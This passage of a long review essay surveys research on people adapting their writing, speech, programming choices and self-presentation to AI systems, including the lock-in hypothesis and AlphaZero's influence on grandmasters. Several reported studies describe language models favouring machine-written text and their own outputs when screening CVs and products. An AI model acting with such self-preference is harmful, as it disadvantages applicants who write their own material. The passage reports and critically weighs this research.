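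This is outward conformity, since a short writing exercise was enough to remove it. But the participants were conforming to what they believed the AI would rate highly, which may have had little to do with any real system. An employer's software might rate warmth highly while applicants hide theirs because they imagine AI as cold and calculating. If the employer then trained its next system on those applications, the applicants would appear unusually analytical in the data because of a popular idea about AI that didn't match the software.

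The effect could also change who gets a job. Participants in the study with the no-assessment group described themselves again at least four days later, some for a different kind of assessor. If an employer took only people who scored above 6 out of 7 for analytical approach, 27% of participants would qualify with an AI assessor but not with a human one. The researchers chose that cut-off, and some people's answers would have crossed it between sessions anyway, so the percentage is best read as an illustration. Telling applicants that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

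### Programming languages and libraries

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which drew more than 30,000 responses, 73% of those who used AI coding tools used them daily. When programmers begin a project, they choose a language and some libraries (packages of ready-made code). If models handle some languages and libraries better than others, programmers have a reason to choose those.

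*Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found that a single model could be much better at using one programming library than a rival that does the same job. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) hypothesizes that AI assistants favour technologies that are already popular, because models learn from huge collections of public code, and that less common ones may lose out.

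Models also choose the library or programming language when a user doesn't specify one. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models coding tasks without specifying either. The models used the numerical library NumPy in up to 45% of cases where the reference solution didn't use it. When asked 100 times each to start a database project, all eight used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of their answers. For five projects where Python is considered a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly, the models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory.

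When Twist and colleagues asked the models to list the best languages or libraries for a project, the rankings only weakly matched what the same models used in their code. A programmer who just asks for a program may therefore get a language or library that the model would not have recommended. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better.

None of this shows that programmers are changing what they do to suit AI. The best-known claim that they are comes from *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, an article by Andrea Griffiths, who works for the code-hosting company GitHub. In August 2025, TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub for the first time. TypeScript is a form of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of data a variable holds, such as text or a number. Griffiths argues that these declarations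 rule out many mistakes an AI could make, so AI tools work better with TypeScript and programmers come to prefer it. InfoQ (2026) describes a "convenience loop" in which the new users then write more TypeScript, which gives models more to learn from and improves them further.

These figures are consistent with programmers switching languages to suit AI, but also with other explanations. According to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025*, the number of people contributing TypeScript code grew by 66% in a year. But the number for Python grew by 48%, and TypeScript's lead was only about 42,000 people out of 2.6 million. Another likely cause, according to InfoQ, is that popular toolkits for building websites now set up new projects in TypeScript by default. GitHub sells an AI coding assistant, so it has an interest in persuading programmers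 that AI compatibility matters. And if declared types prevent errors, people who switch may simply be choosing a better tool, much as farmers who cleaned their wheat for a Chicago grade ended up with cleaner wheat.

A strong convenience loop should also narrow the range of programming languages in use, but there is little sign of this so far. *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, from It's FOSS, notes that nearly 80% of new projects used six languages, but without figures from before AI assistants, we can't tell whether this is a change. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, the ten most-used technologies were mostly the same as the year before. Rust, which the older models never chose, had risen to twelfth place.

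Individual programmers may even be working in more languages. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 programmers on GitHub before and after they began using Claude Code, an agent that can write and test whole programs. In the month they adopted it, the number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Programmers who had previously worked in only a few languages took up the most new ones. About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers excluded code that Claude had helped write.

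Quispe and Xu, who have both worked at GitHub, acknowledge that the timing does not prove that the agent caused the change, because someone about to start a project in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install one. *Beyond Code* (2025) avoids part of this problem by studying a ChatGPT ban that programmers had not chosen. In one group of users, losing access cut the learning of new languages for system programming by about half and for web development by 31%. In another group, the only clear effect was a 30% fall in learning specialised languages.

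So AI seems to make it easier for programmers to try more languages, but models keep using the same few when the choice is left to them. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether a person or a model chooses the language, and agents are making more of the choices. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the changes proposed on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

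Coding agents can change the data used to train later models without first changing what programmers prefer. Suppose programmers are evenly split between two libraries, A and B, but agents use A 95% of the time. If agents write 40% of new code, A will appear in 68% of it (0.4 × 95% plus 0.6 × 50%). If the next model were trained on that code, A would be more than twice as common as B in its training data, even though no programmer's opinion had changed. Studies that count languages or libraries on GitHub would have the same problem, because the counts no longer measure only people's choices.

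The shift to agents has changed how programmers work, as they now spend more of their time giving instructions and checking results. The evidence for the narrower claim, that programmers are changing languages to suit AI, is a plausible mechanism and one suggestive ranking. A better test would be to find a library that a new model suddenly handled well and check whether the library's use rose faster among programmers with that model than among those without it, counting only projects where a person chose the library.

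### Text written for AI readers

Because AI agents can work for hours without supervision, programmers have begun writing files, usually named AGENTS.md, that explain how a project does things and that agents read before they start. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted about 1.4 million of them in public GitHub projects in November 2026, up from roughly 20,000 in August 2025. Of the 100 most-starred projects, 52, including the Linux operating system, had an instruction file of some kind.

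A file like this makes a project legible to a machine, partly by recording things that colleagues used to know without writing down. Much of that knowledge is still unwritten. When Stack Overflow asked where people look for specific answers, 72% named the people they work with and 60% named documentation. GitHub advises companies to write down their patterns and make design decisions explicit because AI tools will copy whatever structure they find, and doing so would also help new colleagues. Rules that experienced programmers apply with judgment are harder to put in a file, and a team that relies on the file may gradually stop passing them on, though nobody has yet shown this happening.

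The scheme is also looser than a state register or a grain grade. Sharma points out that nothing forces an agent to obey the file, and that a rule's wording affects how often agents follow it. That gives programmers a reason to learn which phrasing works and describe their projects in those terms. Agents also wrote 22% of the recent changes to instruction files in the most popular projects, excluding one unusual project, up from 6% a year earlier. Some of the growth in these files may therefore come from agents writing instructions for agents.

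Instruction files are good evidence of a changed practice, but they are new documents that supplement the old ones. There is less evidence that people are rewriting ordinary pages for AI readers, although they have a motive. In a Stack Overflow survey, 70% of respondents said they look for answers by asking an AI, and 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions. A website that wants readers may now have to appear in AI answers. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024) found that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page could make an AI search engine feature it more prominently.

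That experiment shows that rewriting can work, but not how many people do it. Website owners were already adjusting their pages to suit Google's ranking long before chatbots existed, so a page full of statistics and headings might have been written with search rankings in mind. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's term "enveloping", for fitting an environment to what a machine can handle, would cover both kinds of adjustment. Researchers could help separate the causes by comparing archived copies of the same pages from before and after AI search became common, especially if they also compared sites that block AI systems with similar sites that admit them.

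### Does machine-written text win when a machine is judging?

People who think an AI will judge their work are more likely to get help with it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the other half that a graduate student would. They told both groups that captions should be interesting and accurate and should show effort. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% earned a $1 bonus.

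People expecting ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, and spent less time on them. At a given length, their captions were worse, whether graded by doctoral students or a model. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. The researchers could not watch the participants, so they inferred outside help mainly from whether someone had pasted in text. Captions written with help tended to be better, so the help does not explain the drop in quality.

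Like the applicants in the study of AI assessment, the caption writers had to guess what would score well with the AI. They behaved as though longer captions would get better grades and carelessness would go undetected, and even the model's own grades suggest they guessed wrong. Employers may still use AI to judge more people's work because it is so cheap. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with human graders.

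Using AI to write for an AI judge would be more likely to help if models favoured machine-written text. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose among consumer products, academic papers and films from descriptions written by people or by models. The models tended to pick items with machine-written descriptions, and did so more often than human raters. If those descriptions were simply clearer, people should have favoured them just as strongly. But there were few human raters, and people and models may reasonably judge descriptions by different standards.

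Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found something similar with CVs in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They simulated hiring in 24 occupations and estimated that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Each model rated its own writing more highly, so applicants would gain most by using whichever model employers used. A model popular with employers would then become popular with applicants too, producing a monoculture in which many decisions rest on the same model.

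Job applicants would come under more pressure to use AI as others adopted it. As an invented example, suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 20 interviews, and a CV written by AI is 30% more likely to win an interview than one written without it. If nobody uses AI, everyone has a 20% chance. If half of them use it, the rest have a 17.4% chance, and if 90 use it, the remaining ten have a 15.7% chance. Once all 100 use it, everyone is back at 20% and nobody has gained anything, but an applicant who goes back to writing alone will be worse off. Law-school deans were in much the same position with their rankings.

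Each experiment covers one part of the loop. Laurito and colleagues and Xu and colleagues show that a model's choices can reward machine-written text, while Almog and colleagues show that people use more outside help when they expect a machine to judge them. Nobody has followed real applicants to see whether they learn that machine-written CVs do better and change their habits. Many people would use AI to write a CV anyway, because it saves time. So far, the evidence points only to an incentive to conform outwardly, which employers could weaken by changing how their software judges applications.

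### Avoiding the look of AI

When humans judge their work, people often have an incentive to avoid using AI or sounding like it. Participants in the study by Almog and colleagues were about half as likely to use outside tools when they expected a graduate student to read their captions. Many readers now distrust writing that sounds like a chatbot, and some writers say they have given up the em dash because readers take it as a sign of AI.

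Scientific writing offers better evidence than such anecdotes. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta counted words in the abstracts of papers posted online. "Delve", which ChatGPT was known to overuse, had become much more common, but its frequency dropped sharply soon after people began pointing out the overuse in early 2024. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", continued to become more common.

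The drop in words like "delve" has several possible explanations. Researchers who used ChatGPT may have deleted words that would reveal it, while others who had never used it may have avoided "delve" so that nobody would accuse them of doing so. Newer models may also have used the word less. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, though drafts with a record of each edit could.

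People also adapt to AI by avoiding the way it writes. Someone who drops a word they have always liked because a machine also uses it has been influenced by AI, even if AI wrote none of their text. Readers apply the category "sounds like AI" to people as well as to machines, and the category changes as Hacking would have predicted. Once writers know which words mark a text as machine-written, they stop using them, and the list of words goes out of date.

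This resistance probably affects only the features that people notice. "Delve" was rare enough that a sudden increase looked odd, but few readers would be suspicious of "significant". A writer who removes the well-known signs of AI from a draft may still keep its ordinary words, the order of its points and its choice of topics. Speakers have even less chance to edit themselves, so they could pick up a model's vocabulary without noticing.

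## Are models' words and concepts entering human speech and thought?

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of how AI affects people's language, because a chatbot may have produced the writing. The computer scientist Hiromu Yakura told Scientific American that the idea of studying speech came from noticing that Yakura was using "delve" more often. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 740,249 hours of recordings from 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes.

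### The rise of "delve"

The researchers first identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They took texts by people, including scientific abstracts, emails and student essays, and had several of OpenAI's models polish them. For each word, they compared the odds that a document contained it before and after the edit. The odds of an abstract containing "delve" were more than 300 times as high after GPT-4 had polished it. Other words the models used unusually often included "boast", "swift" and "meticulous".

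A word can become more common for reasons unrelated to AI, so Yakura and colleagues estimated how common each favoured word would have been without ChatGPT. They chose about 100 words that the models neither overused nor avoided, and weighted them so that their combined popularity matched the favoured word's over the four years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then used the combined popularity of these words after the release, with the same weights, as the estimate.

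Over the next 18 months, "delve" became significantly more common in academic talks than its comparison series. Among the 20 words the models favoured most, many rose by roughly 25% to 50% a year, others hardly changed, and none fell significantly. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, so the researchers also checked podcasts, keeping only conversations between at least two people. "Delve" rose significantly in podcasts about science and technology, business and education, but not in those about religion or sport.

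A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a weaker pattern. It compared 22.1 million words of conversational podcasts about science and technology from before and after 2022. Of 20 words that AI overuses, 14 became more common and six less common, but only five of the increases were statistically significant. Synonyms of these words showed no overall change. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too few uses to rule out chance, and "realm", another word ChatGPT is thought to overuse, became significantly rarer.

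Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have amplified a fashion that would have continued anyway. A comparison series can account for a steady earlier trend, but not for one that was about to speed up. Anderson and colleagues think that settling the matter would take a long study of individual speakers that records how much AI-written language they encounter and how their vocabulary changes.

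People encounter more of this vocabulary than they used to. In a sample of English-language web pages, Pew Research Center found that words typical of AI rose from about 12 per 10,000 in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that such words became 15.1% more common in news writing on average, while matched ordinary words became 4.5% less common. But the AI-associated words declined in eight of the 34 languages.

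These counts include machine-written text, so they provide little evidence of how people's own language has changed. Averages can also hide large differences between communities. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer sites. Overall, the use of 56 AI-associated words rose about 14% above its earlier trend. It rose about 29% on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and not at all on the third where they edited most. Liu could not see who had used ChatGPT, so the difference might mean that people on the heavily edited sites used AI less or that its typical words were removed.

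### Why a new word is not a new category

Someone who starts saying "delve into" instead of "explore" has picked up a synonym, but their categories are the same. Their categories would change if they began to group things differently. Word counts can't detect that kind of change. In the essay-grader example, teachers say "good writing" as often as before, but what they mean by it changes.

A word can also become more common because people are discussing a new subject rather than copying AI models' style. "Align" became 37% more common in the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, but they suspect this was partly because people were talking more about aligning AI with human values.

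Researchers can look for changes in meaning by collecting many uses of a word and grouping them by context. Accelerate Science (2024), a programme at the University of Cambridge, suggests doing this for "virus" in conversations from before and after the COVID-19 pandemic. If the groups became tighter or moved, people would be using the word differently. The same method could show whether people's meanings are converging. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that a common noun has 10 to 30 variants of its concept among the people who use it, and research finding much less variety in chatbots. People could lose some of those variants even if their vocabulary stayed the same.

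### Moving the line between sad and happy

An experiment on faces comes closer to showing that a category changed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers labeled sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

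The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the faces don't predict a person's answer, the network makes fewer mistakes by choosing the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it labeled every set of faces "more sad".

A new group then judged sets of faces alongside the biased network. For each set, people gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began working with it, their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. When the answers they saw came from other people instead, the bias did not grow.

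In this experiment, the two labels stayed the same but people moved the line between them, which might be what a changed concept looks like on a small scale. However, participants may only have learned that "more sad" was the safer guess, which would have been sensible if they thought the network was better at the task. To show a lasting change, researchers would have to find that the same people still judged faces this way in a different setting, long after they stopped seeing the network's answers. People who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate, so the influence can also be helpful.

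People sometimes reject an AI's definitions. *What Do You Mean?* (2025) describes 20 people making plans with an AI system that offered its own meanings for ordinary words. Fifteen agreed that a "thrilling" activity was a good one, but everyone disagreed when the system described a memorable party as a crowded one.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In the experiment on faces, a bias passed from people to a machine and then to other people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* what would happen if this process continued, with users learning from chatbots and developers training new chatbots on what users write. They argue that a population could settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence would hardly change, which they call lock-in. They expect whole groups to converge because chatbots learn mostly from all users together, whereas recommender systems usually adapt to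 each user.

Their mathematical model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements and reports an overall belief to the AI. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means the listener takes the other's stated confidence at face value, while a weight of 0.1 means the listener counts it for a tenth as much.

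The AI's announcement partly repeats what people told it earlier, but everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence. People therefore count their own evidence a second time, report greater confidence, and then hear the AI repeat that confidence too. In each cycle, the AI multiplies each report by λ₁, and N − 1 people multiply the result by λ₂, so the total weight of the repeated evidence changes by a factor of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

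Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold for lock-in is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

At or below the threshold, everyone's estimate approaches the truth, but above it the group becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. If each trip multiplies the weight of an early measurement's echo by 0.9, about half a percent of that weight remains after 50 trips. If the factor is 1.1, the weight grows to 117 times the original, so chance errors in the first few measurements can overwhelm everything people observe later.

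If 100 people consult one AI (N = 101) and both weights are 0.1, the group is exactly at the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Even slightly higher weights lead to lock-in, although people and the AI would still discount each other's beliefs by almost 90%.

This result depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence as if their reports were independent. If it instead averaged the 100 people's confidence, giving each person a weight of 0.01, lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. They add that fact-checking, and anything an AI learns independently of its users, would work against lock-in.

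The model also assumes everyone is already asking the same question. The unknown number does not depend on what people believe, so a mistake they share never becomes true. The model cannot represent people losing a distinction or starting to ask different questions.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process in words, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people's starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and issued a combined statement, and the people revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority.

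Another model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. In the debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended near one extreme or the other.

Simple averaging would have left the Ginsburg debate near 0.5, so the move to 0.9 probably came from how the language model summarised and revised opinions. Real people would not all share that model's habits, and they would also learn things from outside the conversation. The researchers say future simulations should include new evidence.

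### What WildChat users asked about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations, mostly because they looked automated. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, then arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the root. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

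To measure diversity, the researchers took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and A is the average of T divided by the size of that branch, then

diversity = 1 − log(A) / log(T).

In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of 1,000, A would be 1,000 and diversity would be 0.5. Diversity would be 1 if each pair met only at the root, and 0 if all the concepts were identical.

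The researchers then examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of GPT-4 or of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. They tested for a sudden bend in the diversity trend at each date, because gradual influences, such as people getting used to chatbots, should not cause one. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches.

Other results supported the hypothesis less. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. Users might have moved some tasks from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference in moral, political and religious concepts. The pattern was also weak when they followed the most active 1% of users individually. Diversity on the main measure was lower after more updates, but even if updates had no effect, a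 result at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time. All six measures they tried showed a decline, but it was clear in only two and almost exactly zero in one.

Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity fell when new versions replaced old ones. Each new version differed from the old one in many ways besides having newer training data. If it refused more requests or was better at certain tasks, people might have brought it a narrower range of topics even without a feedback loop. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to different versions, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that altered a chatbot's answers. Either experiment would need to measure more than the topics people raise with the chatbot, since someone who stops asking it about religion may think about religion as much as before.

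### Essays that come out alike

Experiments on writing show more directly that AI can make people's work more similar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 to a group that could use a language model as they liked and 45 to a group that worked without one. Among people who had the model write much of their text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among those without AI. Those people's essays also clustered tightly on a map that places texts with similar meanings close together. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without it.

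The researchers randomly chose who could use AI, but people decided how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay. A second comparison avoids this problem. In 2021, 86 students had drafted essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three language models. The students had made small changes that moved their essays in various directions, while the models made larger changes that moved them in the same direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar.

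This is strong evidence that models make texts more alike, but weaker evidence that they make writers more alike. Heavy users in the first experiment said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, so they evidently still had a sense of that voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written without AI.

AI could change the standards of scientific reviewing. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews submitted to a machine-learning conference. In each pair, a detection tool had classified one review as human-written and the other as AI-generated. The human-written reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. The AI-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13.

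If authors and new reviewers adapted to these priorities, the field's idea of a good paper could change. The study does not follow authors or reviewers over time, so it can't show whether this is happening. More attention to reproducibility might be an improvement.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess provides the best evidence that people can benefit from learning an AI's concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal numerical patterns for ones associated with particular plans. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples.

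Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles, with their rates rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to push a pawn even though this could expose its own king. The grandmaster called this "not natural". Before the training, that player had found none of AlphaZero's plans in four puzzles on the concept, but found two out of four afterwards. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the training and missed one afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

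The evidence is thin, since each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles and the players improved by five, three, two and one puzzles. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, either. Still, the players' comments suggest they understood at least some of the new ideas and didn't just copy moves.

Learning from a machine is also unusually safe in chess. Bad plans lose games even when they are popular, so players can find out whether AlphaZero's concepts are good. They can keep their old ideas too, and use whichever suits the position.

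### Could a predictive model revise a social concept?

The grandmasters knew they were learning new concepts, but people might also adopt a model's concepts without noticing. In a conference talk, the philosopher Lena Wang (2026) proposed that predictive models can act as "conceptual engineers", a term from the branch of philosophy that assesses concepts and tries to improve them. Critics often say that biased models reinforce existing ideas about social groups. Wang argues that some models also construct new ones, which differ from people's own concepts because of unavoidable trade-offs in building a model. People who adopt these new concepts may come to understand themselves differently, and Wang thinks this can change who they are.

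Suppose a school uses a model to identify students "at risk" of dropping out. Teachers might previously have used the phrase for students who seemed unhappy or had stopped trying. The model uses only records, such as absences, marks and changes of address, so it might flag a cheerful student who has moved house three times and miss an unhappy one with good marks. If teachers gradually began using "at risk" to mean the students the model flags, the model would have changed their concept.

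In *Engineering Social Concepts*, Neufeld (2024) describes why social concepts are hard to change. According to leading psychological theories, the parts of these concepts that give rise to stereotypes depend on statistical patterns in people's surroundings, so people can't change those parts unless the world changes too. On this view, a label on a screen would have little effect by itself. But if the school taught flagged students in separate groups, teachers would start to see real differences between them and other students. Wang's proposal is therefore most plausible where a model's predictions have consequences.

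The proposal is a philosophical argument and still needs evidence. In the school example, before the model arrived, researchers could ask teachers to sort old, anonymous student files, including many that the teachers and the model would classify differently. Some schools, chosen at random, would get the model a year before the others. Teachers at all the schools would then sort the files again without seeing the model's answers. If Wang is right, teachers who had worked with the model should now classify the files more as it does, and should continue to do so after their school stops using it.

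Teachers might also move towards the model's category because they had learned something true about who drops out. Researchers could check this with the old files, because those students had graduated or dropped out before the model could affect them. If the teachers' new judgments predicted these outcomes no better than their old ones, better knowledge probably wouldn't explain the change. Researchers should also listen to how teachers talk, because a teacher who says that a student is "at risk on the system, but doing fine" has learned the model's category and kept their own.

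## Would more capable models need people to conform less?

Foresters, grain merchants and Scott's officials simplified partly because nobody could keep track of every tree, sack or village. A language model can process free text, speech and images at little cost. One could therefore argue that as models improve, institutions can take practices as they find them, and people will have less reason to change them.

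### The capacity argument

Insurers have long been limited by how many documents their employees can read. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) explains that employees read medical records and adjusters' notes and code what they find into fixed categories, which the company then uses in its calculations. Much of the detail never reaches the people who set prices because of this limit, but a language model could read all the documents.

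In *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI*, John-Mathews and Cardon (2023) compare two sets of loan data. The older set describes each of 1,000 borrowers with 20 variables and sorts their employment into five categories. The newer one records individual purchases, phone calls, journeys and social media posts. They link this change to people's growing refusal to let a few official categories define them.

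Users can also give a chatbot their own standards. A history department could describe what it values in an essay, add some examples, and ask for comments based on them. It could say that it values an honest change of mind halfway through an argument, which the Texas scoring guide had no level for. Another school could give the same model quite different standards, and in both cases the model would be adapting to the practice.

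A model that can work with almost any set of categories will still use its usual ones for people who don't specify their own. For example, the coding models that Twist and colleagues tested never chose Rust unprompted, even where speed mattered most.

### Rebuilding the surroundings

In the 2013 lecture *Enveloping the World*, the philosopher Floridi offers a reason to expect people to adjust more. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. Engineers used to build one for each machine. A dishwasher, for example, can't wash up as a person does, but it can clean plates inside a closed box with racks that hold them in place. Floridi thinks people are now enveloping much of the world in this way, and asks whether technologies will "force us to adjust to them".

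Floridi develops the idea in Syndicate, an online forum, in a symposium on his 2023 book. He calls a task difficult if it takes skill, as tying a shoelace does, and complex if it takes a lot of computation. Designers succeed by rebuilding the surroundings so that a difficult task becomes a complex one. He also contrasts chess, whose rules define every possible move, with football, whose rules only restrict things people could already do. A computer can generate its own practice games of chess, so designers have a reason to make other activities more like chess.

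Chatbots can handle letters and essays that people wrote for each other, but Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that such models depend on the internet having already made text and pictures machine-readable. People had done much of the adapting to machines before anyone built a chatbot, and for other reasons. Practices that leave few records are a harder case. A nurse who senses from a patient's manner that something is wrong would have to say or type this before a model could use it. That imposes less on the nurse than choosing from a list of codes, but it still changes the work.

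Agents that act on websites provide a more direct test. In *RADAR*, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) asked four models about 20 public services in each of 166 countries, and had agents try to reach the service for obtaining a birth certificate. On ten-point scales, the models' answers scored higher than the agents' average in every country, by a mean of 2.37 points. The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, and newer agents may do better. Still, the models could describe services that agents had trouble reaching.

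Jordan and colleagues advise governments to provide stable links, consistent terminology and machine-readable page structures. This is enveloping, but most of it concerns how websites work, not how officials classify people, and some of it would also help human visitors. The advice on consistent terminology is the most relevant to the worry that AI could reshape practices to fit its own categories, since an office might drop a useful local term because AI agents kept misunderstanding it.

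General-purpose robots are clearer evidence against Floridi. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Nobody had rebuilt those homes for them. But the robots made mistakes, and a robot that can cope with a messy kitchen may still work faster in a tidy one. St. Louis could handle grain in sacks, but at a higher cost. Similarly, people may still profit from enveloping even if more capable machines no longer need it.

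### Detailed input, few labels

A system may take in a lot of detail and then discard nearly all of it. *Getting in the Door* (2024) tested language models on applications for free legal help. People described their problems in their own words, and the model classified them as eligible, ineligible or needing to give more information. An expert judged 73% of the overall results correct, but found that the system had missed useful follow-up questions in 63% of cases. The system also failed to recognise how serious a flimsy door or lock could be. A better model might recognise this, but the office would still have to accept or refuse the case.

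The hiring company pymetrics worked in much the same way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. A model converted each person's play into a score between 0 and 1. The result was "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it, although some employers preferred three or five levels.

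Applicants want a good result, so they still have a reason to adapt when a model can take in richer input. Richer input may make adapting harder, because nobody can easily tell which details matter, but people also act on guesses. In the studies of the AI assessment effect, applicants presented themselves as more analytical without knowing what the AI could take in.

Institutions also want records they can compare. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) describes software that turns doctors' free-text reports into standard records for research. This supports the argument that more capable models need people to conform less, since the doctors can keep writing as they like. But the standard records still leave things out, and if a hospital later used them to judge its doctors, the doctors would have a reason to write with the records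 in mind.

More capable models may also change who makes decisions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather everything people know about their own circumstances. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this limit by recording knowledge that was previously hard to put into words and processing far more of it. They expect larger firms and less independence for local managers, though they discuss conditions that could favour decentralisation.

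Suppose a chain of cafés learns so much about each neighbourhood that head office can choose every menu. The menus might suit local tastes better. But the managers would no longer run their cafés by their own standards, and fewer people would be able to notice if head office had the wrong idea of a good café.

### Categories that people cannot see

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, accept part of the capacity argument. "High-tech modernism" is their term for using machine learning to organise social, economic and political life. They say machine learning discards much less information than a traditional bureaucracy and can use far narrower categories. Netflix, for example, puts each viewer in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities". What people watch can move them to another group, and might lead the system to create a new one.

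They object that people cannot contest a label they do not know about. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly relied on categories such as sex and race, and some refused to lend in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone could see this on a map and object. Individual credit scores made such objections harder, and later systems used signals as obscure as the average battery level of a borrower's phone, which people do not organise around politically. John-Mathews and Cardon add that without fixed groups to compare, it is harder to show that a system treats anyone unfairly.

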